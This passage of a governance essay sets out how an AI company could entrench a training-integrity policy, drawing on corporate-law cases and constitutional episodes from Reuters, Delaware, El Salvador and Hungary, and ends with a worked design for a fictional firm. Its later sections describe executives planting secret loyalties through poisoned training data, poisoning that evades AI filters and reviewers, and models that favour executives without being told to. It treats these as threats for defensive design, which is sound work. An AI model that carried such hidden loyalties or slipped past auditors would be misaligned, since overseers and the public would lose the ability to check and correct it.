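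This leaves some room for a challenge if executives move a company to escape a particular rule. Suppose a guardian refuses to let them drop the two approvals, and a month later they propose a Nevada charter that omits the policy. A stockholder could argue that the executives would gain something much more definite than TripAdvisor's controller did. But the court might not count freedom from a safety rule as a personal benefit, so the charter should require the larger vote for the move itself. Such a requirement can stop a move, as it did when Weatherford failed to win the 75% approval it needed to move to Texas.

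### A checklist of side routes

The merger cases favour naming each transaction, since a phrase such as "or otherwise" may not be enough. A charter clause for the sample policy could read:

> The company must obtain the vote and guardian's consent required to amend clauses 1 to 3 before it merges, consolidates, converts, dissolves, moves to another jurisdiction, or transfers or licenses its models or training systems. Neither is required if the guardian confirms in writing that everyone who trains those models afterwards must follow rules at least as strict, and that the guardian can enforce them.

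Like the wording in *Avatex*, the second sentence reduces the burden on the company by leaving it free to make deals that preserve the protection. A buyer willing to adopt the policy would not need the larger vote, and the guardian would have less power to demand unrelated concessions. A company that lets many customers fine-tune its models would need a standard exception, or the guardian would have to review every contract.

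The table sets out a drafting answer for each route and what it is likely to cost.

| Side route | Drafting answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, consolidation or conversion | Name each one and require the same approval unless the policy survives | Some buyers will offer less or walk away |
| A second amendment procedure or emergency power | Make one procedure exclusive and let it prevail over general powers | Urgent repairs must wait for the guardian |
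| New directors | Set the threshold as a fraction and entrench a cap on board size | The company may struggle to add directors it needs |
| New voting shares | Give the guardian its own class vote and bar new shares of that class | Investors have to accept a veto that they cannot outvote |
| Bylaws, resolutions and contracts | Require the same approval for anything that reduces the policy's effect | More disputes over whether a routine change counts |
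| Control of money and staff | Guarantee the guardian's and auditor's budgets, access and terms of office | The company pays even when they do poor work |
| Transfer of models to an affiliate or licensee | Bind the recipient and let the guardian pause the transfer | Slower deals and fewer willing partners |
| Reincorporation | Require the same approval unless the new charter keeps the policy and the guardian's powers | The company may have to stay in a state whose law no longer suits it |

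## Providing for lawful change: deliberate unbinding and when it is legitimate

A drafter who blocks every way around a training-integrity policy has to leave one lawful way to amend it, because some changes will be improvements. If nobody can make those changes lawfully, staff will start to ignore the policy or stretch its meaning. The hard part is designing an amendment process that allows needed corrections but does not let executives escape the policy.

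### The argument over binding successors

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that time. He thought a power of repeal was not enough because a faction can block repeal even when most people want it. Madison replied that later generations benefit from some of the debts and improvements they inherit, so they can fairly share the cost. He also warned that laws with an expiry date would make property rights uncertain as the date approached.

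Modern critics add that earlier generations may have entrenched a bad or one-sided policy. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024) cites constitutional property rights, abortion bans and balanced-budget rules as examples. It also notes that legal realists see entrenchment as one more way for part of society to impose its views on the rest.

In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that legislatures should be allowed to bind their successors. By tradition, an American legislature may not pass an ordinary statute that a later majority cannot repeal. Posner and Vermeule saw no good basis for this ban, because legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. The power to entrench statutes could also let a legislature make promises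 that people would believe.

Two other law professors, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, objected that a bare majority could then impose a rule that only a larger majority could undo, like Elster's imagined assembly of 51%. They would let a legislature entrench a rule only by the same supermajority that repeal would require. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many American states follow, applies this principle to companies. Delaware does not, so a simple majority of the votes can normally add an 80% clause to a charter. An AI company could voluntarily follow the stricter practice, which would make its policy harder to dismiss as the work of a temporary majority.

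In *Why entrench?*, Barber (2016) starts from the rules an institution ordinarily uses to make law, such as its quorum and the number of votes a measure needs. The institution should have chosen these default rules for good reasons, so anyone who departs from them should explain why. According to Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, Barber also considers which kinds of entrenchment suit which reasons for entrenching.

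The reason for entrenching the sample policy is that the default rules let executives amend a rule meant to restrain them. That is a reason to take the decision away from executives, but not to make the policy hard for everyone to change. If the auditor, the guardian and outside stockholders all want a better approval procedure, the reason for entrenchment doesn't justify making them wait.

Jefferson's objection applies less to investors, who choose to buy shares under a charter they can read and can sell them if they dislike it. Employees and the public never agreed to the charter, but a training-integrity policy mostly protects them. The stronger, practical objection is that a policy written in 2026 may be out of date long before 19 years have passed.

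### Whether a strict rule means fewer changes

The difficulty of an amendment procedure may be a weaker predictor of constitutional change than drafters expect. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) used data on national constitutions and their amendments to compare formal difficulty with what they call amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They could not observe these attitudes directly, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. This rate predicted constitutional change better than the choice of amendment rule did.

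Germany and Japan show how much a constitution's rated difficulty of amendment can differ from how often it is amended. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes an earlier study that ranked both countries' constitutions equally among the hardest to amend. Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times, while Japan has never amended its constitution.

A country's earlier amendment rate is an imperfect measure of its amendment culture because it may also reflect how strict the amendment rule was. The United States never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree to an amendment. By this measure, American amendment culture is frozen, but the unanimity rule may explain the lack of amendments better than a reluctance to amend. The earlier rate may also reflect lasting features of a country's politics, such as how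 many parties have to agree.

The finding concerns states and may not carry over to companies, but it still gives an assessor a reason to look at how a company has treated its other safety policies. A company that rewrites them every few months will probably get the votes to rewrite an entrenched one too, unless somebody outside its management has to agree.

### A guardian that agreed: Reuters

When Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a company run by trustees. The trustees had to protect the Reuters Trust Principles, which date from 1941 and include a commitment that Reuters would never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. The Founders Share let them outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control or change the protected articles. The articles also barred any shareholder from owning more than 15% of Reuters.

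In May 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business. The trustees could have refused, but they waived the limit, and the purchase went through in April 2008. They obtained several things in return:

- The combined company adopted the Trust Principles for its whole business.
- The trustees received a Founders Share in the new company.
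- Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles.
- The trustees' approval covered Woodbridge only while the Thomson family controlled it.

The trustees' chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the future of Reuters came before the principles, which would mean nothing if the company could not survive alone. This argument is serious, but Reuters was profitable by 2007, after heavy losses a few years earlier, so it did not face immediate collapse. The trustees gave up the ban on a single controlling owner to preserve editorial independence, which they may have valued more.

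The Founders Share worked as a veto because Thomson needed the trustees' consent and had to offer terms for it. It did not guarantee that the trustees would use the veto. If a guardian can waive any part of the sample policy, the policy is binding only as far as the guardian chooses. A charter could let the guardian accept different approvers or a new form of log, but not a change that let one person set a model's goals alone.

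### A legislature that lowered the vote: Delaware

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a public benefit stated in its charter. When Delaware created this form in 2013, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of each class of its stock to adopt it. The legislature reduced this to two thirds of the voting stock in 2015. In 2020 it dropped the special requirement, so the ordinary majority of outstanding votes was enough.

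The legislature had good reason to lower the required vote, since few companies could persuade 90% of their stockholders to accept a public duty. In 2021 the software company Veeva became the first listed company to convert. But the 2020 law also reduced the vote a public benefit corporation needed to give up its status from two-thirds to a majority, unless its charter said otherwise.

Stockholders who had relied on the statute's two-thirds rule lost it without a vote. A company that wants the higher threshold should therefore repeat it in its charter, as Volkswagen's articles repeated the 80% rule.

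Elon Musk's AI company xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, so Delaware's thresholds did not apply to it. It had given up that status by May 2024, but the change became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. Even if xAI met every legal requirement, employees, customers and the public had no chance to object beforehand. An exit clause for the sample policy should require the company to publish the proposed change before the vote, because people may not notice a legal filing.

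### A captured system: El Salvador

El Salvador's 1983 constitution had several of the protections that the sample policy needs. It barred presidents from serving consecutive terms and made the principle of alternation in the presidency unamendable. One legislature had to approve an amendment, and the next had to ratify it by two thirds. President Nayib Bukele's allies removed these protections in four steps:

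1. On 1 May 2021 a newly elected legislature dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general, and installed replacements the same day.
2. In September 2021 the new judges ruled that a president could seek a second consecutive term. Bukele won one in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote.
3. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to change the amendment rule, and its successor ratified the change in January 2025. A single legislature could now amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote.
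4. On 31 July 2025 the legislature approved and ratified an amendment that allowed unlimited re-election and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. The vote was 57 to 3.

The last two steps worked like a two-step amendment, in which the legislature first loosened the amendment rule and then used the easier rule to pass a separate amendment on re-election. The first change followed the old procedure, but no election fell between the two votes on it, because voters had already chosen the next legislature in February 2024. Those voters had returned Bukele and his party by huge margins, as his supporters can fairly point out, but they had not approved unlimited re-election. The legislature adopted it within a day of its proposal, and by then nobody with the power to block it was independent of the president.

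The legislature replaced the interpreter four years before it used the easier amendment rule, and each later step met less resistance. At a company, an assessor should therefore raise the alarm when executives replace a guardian, without waiting for them to amend the policy.

### A successor with a supermajority: Hungary

In Hungary, a new government used its supermajority to undo what the old one had entrenched. The Fidesz party governed from 2010 to 2026 and adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in 2011. The constitution requires parliament to regulate about 35 areas by "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds vote. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, explains that these areas include family policy and taxation, so a government with a simple majority could not have changed policy in them.

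Fidesz's appointees reinforced these laws. CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* explains that parliament could pass a budget only if a three-member Fiscal Council approved it. The council could refuse a budget that would push public debt above half of GDP, or raise debt that was already above that level. If parliament had no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it. Officials chosen under Fidesz could therefore have brought down a government that had beaten Fidesz in an election.

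In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. With nine fewer, it could have formed a government but not changed a cardinal law without other parties' votes. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, nearly the same result as Fidesz had in 2022. The two-thirds threshold never required the consent of two thirds of voters, because the electoral system magnified the winner's share of seats, much as high-vote stock magnifies a founder's voting power.

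Tisza acted quickly. An amendment in June limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which prevented the former prime minister, Viktor Orbán, from returning. A larger package, the 17th amendment, passed on 13 July by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, as bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026) reports. It made these changes, among others:

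- It took tax policy, public finances, state assets and sales of farmland out of the areas that need cardinal laws.
- It abolished the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget.
- It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom parliament had elected in 2024.
- It restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the 15.
- It let the constitutional judges choose their own president and review laws on public finances again.
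- It barred members of parliament from standing again after 12 years in office.

Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his term, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026). The government had said it would start proceedings to remove him if he refused, so his signature was little evidence of independent consent.

The Constitutional Court did not stop the amendments either. A 2013 Fidesz amendment had limited the court to checking whether parliament had followed the right procedure. In August 2026 the court relied on that limit to reject challenges to both of Tisza's amendments, as the legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi describes in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026). Some judges criticised the amendments but agreed that they had no power to review them. Péter Polt, the court's president, whose term the age limit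 ended, argued for a wider power of review. A founder who weakens a guardian should expect the same reversal, because the guardian will also be less able to restrain whoever controls the company next.

Magyar said that Tisza's two-thirds majority was a mandate to dismantle Orbán's system and that failing to use it would betray the nation. The Heritage Foundation's *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* calls this argument constitutionally dangerous, because winning an election allows a party to replace a government but does not authorise everything it does next. Gizińska notes the paradox that Tisza used its large majority to push constitutional changes quickly through parliament, a method for which people had long criticised Fidesz. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) compares the age limit for constitutional judges with Fidesz's 2011 decision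 to lower the retirement age for all judges to 62 and force out senior ones.

The most useful criticism comes from three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, who wanted much of the system dismantled. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) accept that a government may in exceptional cases remove officials before their fixed terms end, and they think President Sulyok's conduct could have justified his removal. But they say the government should explain a removal clearly, consult widely, do no more than necessary and choose successors by an independent procedure. Hungary's government gave the public five days to comment and offered almost no reasons for removing him.

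Fazekas and colleagues argue that parliament should have removed more judges by ending the terms of all those whom Fidesz had chosen without real participation by the opposition. Unlike an age limit, this criterion would have addressed the actual defect, which was how the judges were appointed. They object most strongly to the 12-year limit for members of parliament, which had little to do with restoring the rule of law. By Gizińska's count, it will prevent 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again.

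The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026) had given the government a practical reason to take more time. If the government followed procedure carefully, the officials it wanted to remove could not use procedural arguments to obstruct it.

The government has promised a slower process for a new constitution. A draft law published in December 2026 would create a 40-member body to comment on the text, with the governing party nominating ten of the members. Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026) reports that the government would have to give detailed reasons for ignoring any of the body's proposals, and would ask parliament to arrange a referendum on the final text. The body could not block anything, so the referendum would be the only consent from outside parliament. Tisza also plans a more proportional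 electoral law that would make it harder for any party, including itself, to win two thirds of the seats, according to Info.sk's *Éra Viktora Orbána sa už nezopakuje!*.

### Telling repair from capture

Four safeguards help distinguish a legitimate change from an abuse: consent from someone independent of those who gain, a delay before the change takes effect, published reasons, and a vote by the people the rule protects.

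| Change | Independent consent | Delay | Published reasons | Vote by those protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 2008 | Yes, from the trustees | Eleven months from agreement to completion | Yes | Shareholders voted, but journalists and readers did not |
| Delaware, 2020 | Yes, from the legislature | Little | Yes | No |
| xAI, 2024 | None made public | No public notice | None at the time | None by the public |
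| El Salvador, 2025 | No | None | Only in a brief debate | No |
| Hungary, July 2026 | No | Five days for comments | Very brief | No |

Hungary's July amendment does little better than El Salvador's, although the two had different aims. To distinguish them, an assessor also has to ask who gains, as when judging a new interpretation of a rule. El Salvador's amendment let the sitting president stay indefinitely. Tisza used Hungary's amendment to restore the court's power to review its budgets and give judges more say over their leaders, but also to remove opponents and bar many of them from the next election. The Center for American Progress notes that parliament will still choose new constitutional judges under the old system, which now favours Tisza.

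An honest reformer therefore has good reason to accept the safeguards even when it could win without them. Hungary's government might have kept most of its package after a two-month consultation, and critics would have had less reason to call it revenge. The exception is a reform whose targets could use the delay to defeat it, as Hungary's Fiscal Council might have done by vetoing the budget. A company could prevent this by freezing the disputed power during the notice period. For example, if stockholders propose to replace a guardian that has stopped doing its job, neither the guardian nor the executives should be able to approve a weaker policy before the vote.

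Independent consent matters most of the four. El Salvador's next legislature ratified the change to the country's amendment rule about nine months later, but the delay achieved little because the same party controlled both legislatures. Publishing reasons also helps only if somebody can act on them. A stockholder vote can supply independent consent only if founders and executives do not hold most of the votes it requires.

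A training-integrity policy protects everyone who might be harmed by a model with secret aims, so the people it protects are hard to poll. Outside stockholders are an imperfect substitute, because they may profit from faster training. A company could also ask its technical staff for an advisory vote by secret ballot and publish the result. Staff depend on the company for their pay, but they are more likely than investors to notice that a harmless-looking amendment would let one person change a model in secret.

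### Sunset clauses, periodic votes and emergency suspension

Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, describes entrenchment as ranging from provisional to permanent. A drafter can place a rule between those extremes by deciding in advance when it may lapse, come up for review or give way to an emergency.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed, so a minority large enough to block renewal can end the rule. If the sample policy expires after five years and renewal requires two thirds of all votes, an executive with 34% could end it by not voting, even though that executive could not repeal a permanent policy alone.

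Sunset clauses therefore suit powers better than restraints, because a founder must persuade others to extend high-vote shares that are due to expire but can simply wait for a restraint to expire. For the sample policy, an expiry date makes sense for exceptions that the guardian has granted, such as permission to correct duplicate files without two signatures. Similarly, a Canadian legislature may declare that a law applies despite some constitutional rights, but the declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, as Quebec did in 2024 for its law on religious symbols. The deadline forces a new public decision, although a majority can keep renewing the declaration.

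A periodic vote can force a review without letting the rule lapse. New York's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 20 years, close to Jefferson's interval, whether to hold a convention to revise it. Voters said no in 1977, 1997 and 2017, and the constitution stayed in force each time. A company could hold a similar vote on its training policy every three years, after the auditor had published a report on how well the policy had worked. A vote for revision should start the amendment procedure but leave the old text in force until a new one passes. The drawback is that each vote gives executives an opportunity to campaign against the policy.

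Emergency suspension is the fastest way to lift an entrenched rule and the easiest to abuse. In March 2022, after a wave of gang killings, El Salvador's legislature suspended several constitutional rights for 30 days, then renewed the suspension every month for more than three years. The 30-day limit provided little protection because the same majority approved each extension. South Africa's 1996 constitution makes extensions harder. A state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it once for up to three months, and every later extension needs a 60% vote.

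A company could copy that rising threshold, but it should also limit what an emergency allows. If a model starts behaving dangerously, one person may need to stop a training run or withdraw the model immediately. Neither action gives the model new aims, so the policy can permit both without the usual two approvals. Retraining the model should still require two approvals, because a hidden change made during the emergency would remain after the normal rules resumed. Withdrawing the model gives the company time to find two approvers. The log and the auditor's access should continue throughout the emergency.

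## Entrenching a training-integrity policy: a worked design

Larkfield AI is a fictional, privately held Delaware company, and the design for it is the author's illustration. Larkfield trains large AI models, and its founders are its senior executives. They want to entrench the sample policy, which requires two approvals for changes to training, a permanent log and an outside audit. The founders may well be sincere, but the design has to hold even if one of them later wants a model that secretly works for him.

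### The threat from inside the company

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that the leaders of an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty to themselves and use them to seize power. A later paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, says that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that auditors who can only question those models may not find them. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior may have had an innocent cause, but a crude loyalty could look much the same from outside.

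An executive who wanted to instil a loyalty in a model would most likely do it through the training data. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between the public text a model learns from first and the mostly private data developers use to refine it afterwards. Anyone can plant text on the internet, but an outsider cannot know whether it will get through the developer's filters. Someone with inside access can study the filters and write data that passes them. In one experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A loyalty that worked without a trigger would probably be harder to instil.

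Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, assumes in its most favourable scenario that AI companies already stop anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audit their models, and track all training data in a tamper-proof way. Larkfield's rules have to keep those measures in place even when an executive would prefer to drop them.

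### A short principle, with methods below it

Larkfield puts a principle in its charter and the technical detail in a separate document, the Methods Standard. The principle reads:

> No person or AI system may set or change a model's aims secretly or on one person's authority. This rule covers the model's weights, training data, rewards and standing instructions, and the systems that train and run it. The company must record every such change in a log that nobody can alter or erase. An outside auditor must be able to inspect the log, the data and the model.

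The second sentence adapts a definition from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, where preserving integrity means that nobody can make unauthorised or secret edits to weights, training data or training infrastructure. Larkfield adds standing instructions to that list because Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace them with a version that contains a backdoor trigger. The principle names AI systems because a model that helps train its successor could tamper with it too.

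Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code lets most charter provisions depend on facts outside the charter, including "a determination or action by any person or body", as long as the charter clearly states how those facts affect the provision. Larkfield's charter can therefore require compliance with the Methods Standard in force at the time and specify who may change it.

Suppose Larkfield had instead frozen clause 1 of the sample policy in its charter, so that two named people had to approve every change to data or rewards. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any time in August 2026. If Larkfield had as many agents, and each proposed one such change a week, each approver would have 4.8 seconds per change in a 40-hour week. The approvers would soon sign without reading, and an executive could get a poisoned file into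 the data with two genuine signatures.

A better method today would be to have two people approve each new data source, each new reward, and the rules under which AI agents may edit either. Reviewers could then check a random sample of the edits, though sampling often misses small attacks. If an executive hid 250 poisoned files among a million, a sample of 1,000 would have a 22% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to sample about 12,000 files, and they would still have to recognise a poisoned file when they saw it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

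Larkfield will probably need AI reviewers, and the auditor, not an executive, should instruct them. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) found that models reporting to a chief executive were significantly more likely to recommend cutting investment when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings. Nobody had told the models to favour the executive, and a generic disclosure of the conflict did not eliminate the effect. The study concerned investment spending rather than training data, but it is reason enough for this precaution. The auditor should also use another developer's models where it can. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* similarly advises governments to source evaluation tools independently of the systems being evaluated.

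Entrenching the sample policy would preserve another weakness. Under the policy, neither approver may report to the other, but both could report to the chief executive. Larkfield's Methods Standard therefore requires one approver to work for the outside guardian.

| Principle in the charter | Method at the start | Why it may need replacing |
|---|---|---|
| No secret changes, and none on one person's authority | Two people approve new data sources, new rewards and the rules for AI agents | Agents may propose too many of these for people to review |
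| A complete record that nobody can alter | Write-once storage, with signed copies of the model at set intervals | Better ways to verify a training run may appear |
| Inspection by an outside auditor | Tests of the model's behaviour and study of its internal workings | New attacks may evade them |

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have developers save detailed data about every training step, but they expect this to create major storage problems. They consider all the main defences seriously underdeveloped, so Larkfield should expect to revise its methods often. The company publishes each version of the Methods Standard but leaves out how its data filters work, since an attacker could use that information. The guardian and the auditor see the full text.

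### Testing thresholds on Larkfield's voters

Four groups hold Larkfield's votes. Its strategic partners are companies that supply it with computing power or sell its models.

| Group | Share of all votes | Share without the founders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 30% | – |
| Financial investors | 30% | 42.9% |
| Strategic partners | 24% | 34.3% |
| Employees | 16% | 22.9% |

The next table assumes that everyone votes and that each group votes as a block.

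| Groups in favour | Share of all votes | At two thirds | At 75% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, investors and partners | 84% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Founders, investors and employees | 76% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Founders, partners and employees | 70% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Investors, partners and employees | 70% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All four | 100% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

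At a two-thirds threshold, the founders, partners and employees can together weaken the policy even if every investor objects. A 75% threshold gives the investors a veto, but it also gives the founders one, so they could stop the other three groups from strengthening the policy, which they can't do at two thirds. At 85% every group has a veto, including the employees, who hold 16%.

Excluding the founders' votes works better. Any two of the other groups then make a simple majority. Investors and partners together meet a two-thirds threshold with 77.1%, while investors and employees fall just short with 65.7%. The result is the same at 75%, and at 85% all three groups have to agree.

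A funding round could give investors a simple majority of these outside votes. Suppose Larkfield sells investors new shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones, and every share, old or new, carries one vote. Investors then hold 44% of all votes and 57.9% of the outside votes, so under a simple-majority rule they could approve a weaker policy without the partners or employees. A two-thirds rule that counted everyone's votes would also let a weaker policy pass without them, because founders and investors together would have 68%. If Larkfield requires two thirds of the outside votes, investors still need the partners or the employees.

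Larkfield therefore requires two thirds of all outstanding outside votes to weaken the principle, in addition to the ordinary statutory vote. The threshold is high, but the clause is short and the methods under it can change without a stockholder vote. Larkfield adopts the principle by the same two-thirds vote, so the principle needs support from both investors and partners from the start.

A change that strengthens the principle needs only an ordinary majority of all votes. Investors and partners together hold 54%, so they could pass one over the founders' objection if the board proposes it. A board that the founders control can refuse to do so, and the design doesn't fully prevent this, but the guardian can publicly ask for stricter methods.

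The charter excludes votes held by founders, other executives, their relatives and trusts, and anyone who has agreed to vote with them. The remaining votes are still an imperfect check, partly because the partners depend on the founders for contracts. Larkfield therefore also needs a guardian with no stake in the business.

### An outside guardian

The guardian is a trust with five trustees. It holds the only share of a separate class, which gives it no right to dividends and no say over directors, funding or products. Any amendment that weakens the principle requires the trust's written consent. The trust has 21 days to object to changes to the Methods Standard, on the grounds in the sample veto clause based on the Belgian decrees. It must publish its reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

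Larkfield has to write these powers into the charter as special rights of the trust's guardian share, because the automatic class vote might not cover an amendment that deleted the two approvals. Section 242 of the Delaware Code also gives a class a vote on any increase in its authorised shares, although a charter can remove that vote. Larkfield's charter authorises only one guardian share and leaves that vote in place, so the founders can't create a second one and give it to a friend without the trust's consent.

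One trustee's term ends each year, and a three-member panel chooses the successor. Larkfield's technical staff elect one panel member by secret ballot, outside stockholders elect another, and an arbitration institution names the third. Founders and executives have no vote. The same panel chooses the first five trustees, whose terms run from one year to five, because trustees appointed by the founders would be friendly to them. A trustee can be removed early only if the independent interpreter finds that the trustee has committed serious misconduct or is incapacitated.

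Larkfield pays the trust's costs two years in advance, at no less than 0.1% of what it spends on training. If Larkfield spent $2 billion a year on training, the trust would receive at least $2 million a year. That would pay for a small technical staff and occasional litigation, though the right figure would depend on how much of the approval work the trust did itself.

The trust and the auditor can inspect the log, the training data and the model's weights without asking an executive for a summary. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data, and a team that could only query the model failed. Most outside auditors today have at most query access.

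The charter also attaches to the trust's share a special right to sue to stop a breach. Section 102(f) of the Delaware Code bars a charter from making stockholders pay the company's legal fees when they sue as stockholders, so executives can't use such a term to deter the trust from suing. A contract under section 122(18) repeats the trust's consent rights, in case a court finds a defect in the charter.

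Larkfield can claim damages from an officer who breaks the rule. Delaware law lets a charter shield officers from some claims, but not from claims brought by the company or on its behalf. The board would normally decide whether to bring such a claim, which is a weakness if the officer controls the board. An order stopping a training run is therefore more useful to the trust than a claim for damages.

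### An independent interpreter

The trust should not make the final decision on the limits of its own veto, so Larkfield uses a standing panel of three arbitrators. The arbitration institution appoints them, and two must have experience training AI models. The company, the trust or the auditor can ask the panel whether something counts as a change to a model's aims, whether an amendment weakens the principle, or whether a refusal meets the stated grounds.

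The panel answers in writing within 14 days. Until then everyone follows the stricter reading, so an executive can't gain an advantage by starting a training run and arguing about definitions while it continues. The panel also appoints someone to argue for the stricter reading if neither the trust nor the auditor does so. The trust can still grant small exceptions, but each one expires after a year.

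Section 102(d) gives the panel a plausible legal basis too, but a court may still decide for itself what the charter means. Larkfield can reduce that risk by asking the panel factual questions about particular changes, such as whether a dataset would teach a model to favour a named person. Judges are more likely to defer to specialists on such questions than on the meaning of a legal right.

### Side routes

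Larkfield's charter names the transactions and powers in the side-route checklist and requires the same approvals for each one unless the protection would survive it. Strategic partners need more specific rules, because a partner that supplies computing power already runs Larkfield's models on its own machines and so may be able to train them without a formal transfer.

The charter therefore covers any arrangement that gives someone else a usable copy of a model's weights, whatever its stated purpose. The recipient must accept the principle, keep a log that the auditor can read, and let the trust enforce the agreement. Customers who fine-tune a model through Larkfield's service do not receive the weights, so a standard exception covers them. Larkfield logs their changes and keeps each customer's version separate from the models it offers to others.

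Someone could avoid the approvals by swapping the model after training. Larkfield therefore requires two digital signatures before a model can run in its products, one from the company and one from the trust. The signatures cover both the weights and the standing instructions.

### Lawful exit and emergency suspension

To weaken the principle, Larkfield must publish the new wording and its reasons 90 days before the vote. The amendment needs two thirds of the outside votes, the ordinary statutory vote and the trust's consent. Larkfield then waits six months before filing the amendment with the state, and any training run that began under the old rule finishes under that rule. Section 242 lets the board keep the power to abandon an approved amendment before it takes effect, so Larkfield can withdraw the amendment if the auditor finds a problem during the wait.

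These steps also apply to the ban on changing a model on one person's authority. Larkfield allows the ban to be amended, slowly and in public, because a clause prohibiting any amendment might be void in Delaware.

In an emergency, any authorised engineer can stop a training run or withdraw a model without approval. The chief executive and one of the trust's staff can also suspend parts of the Methods Standard for seven days. The trust may extend the suspension once, to 30 days in total, and must publish the extension. After that, the company has to change the methods by the usual procedure. The principle stays in force throughout.

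The suspension should expire in the company's systems as well as on paper. Engineers receive temporary permissions that stop working at the deadline, so nobody has to decide to restore the old controls. A model retrained during the suspension needs the usual approvals and a review by the auditor before it can go back into use.

### Attack 1: a redefined term

The chief executive wants Larkfield's main model to follow his opinions. He asks an engineer to add 5,000 sample answers that quote his public statements. His lawyers write a memo saying that the answers set the model's "tone", which is different from its aims.

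If the engineer asks for approval, the design stops the attack. One of the two approvers works for the trust, and the chief executive's lawyers have no power to interpret the principle. The panel can examine what the sample answers would teach the model, and the stricter reading applies during its review.

The executive could avoid the argument by describing the files as a correction to the model's writing style. An approver with hundreds of requests might accept that description. The design would then expose the attack rather than prevent it, and only if the auditor later opened the files and asked why so many quoted the same person. By then the model might have been in use for months.

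The design misses a more sophisticated version. Data prepared with a technique such as Phantom Transfer might contain no suspicious statements, so approvers could read every file without seeing its purpose. Tests of the finished model may not help either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models trained to be misaligned. The log would still record the data and who submitted it, which could help investigators once someone developed a better test.

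### Attack 2: a training run at an affiliate

The founders set up a separate company, Larkfield Research, which they own personally. They send it a copy of a model "for evaluation". Larkfield trains the model to favour the founders and returns it as an improved version.

The design stops the returned model from entering Larkfield's products, because the trust will not sign a model without a complete training record. If the founders give notice of the original transfer, the trust can also block it until Larkfield Research accepts the principle. Calling the transfer an evaluation does not exempt it, because the charter covers any usable copy of the weights.

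Larkfield Research might instead offer the altered model directly to customers. If it had accepted the principle, the trust could sue to enforce the agreement. If the founders had copied the weights secretly, the design would at best expose the transfer through access logs or a tip from an employee, and by then a court order might come too late.

The design does not cover a model that the founders train from scratch at another company, with other investors' money and no help from Larkfield. Larkfield's charter does not bind that company. Contracts could restrict the founders from competing while they work for Larkfield, but covering such models at every company would require legislation.

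### Attack 3: a friendly guardian

The founders spend several years cultivating the trustees by inviting them to conferences, funding their research and hinting at well-paid positions. One seat opens each year, and each time a sympathetic trustee replaces a stricter one. The third such appointment, at least two years after the first, gives the founders a majority.

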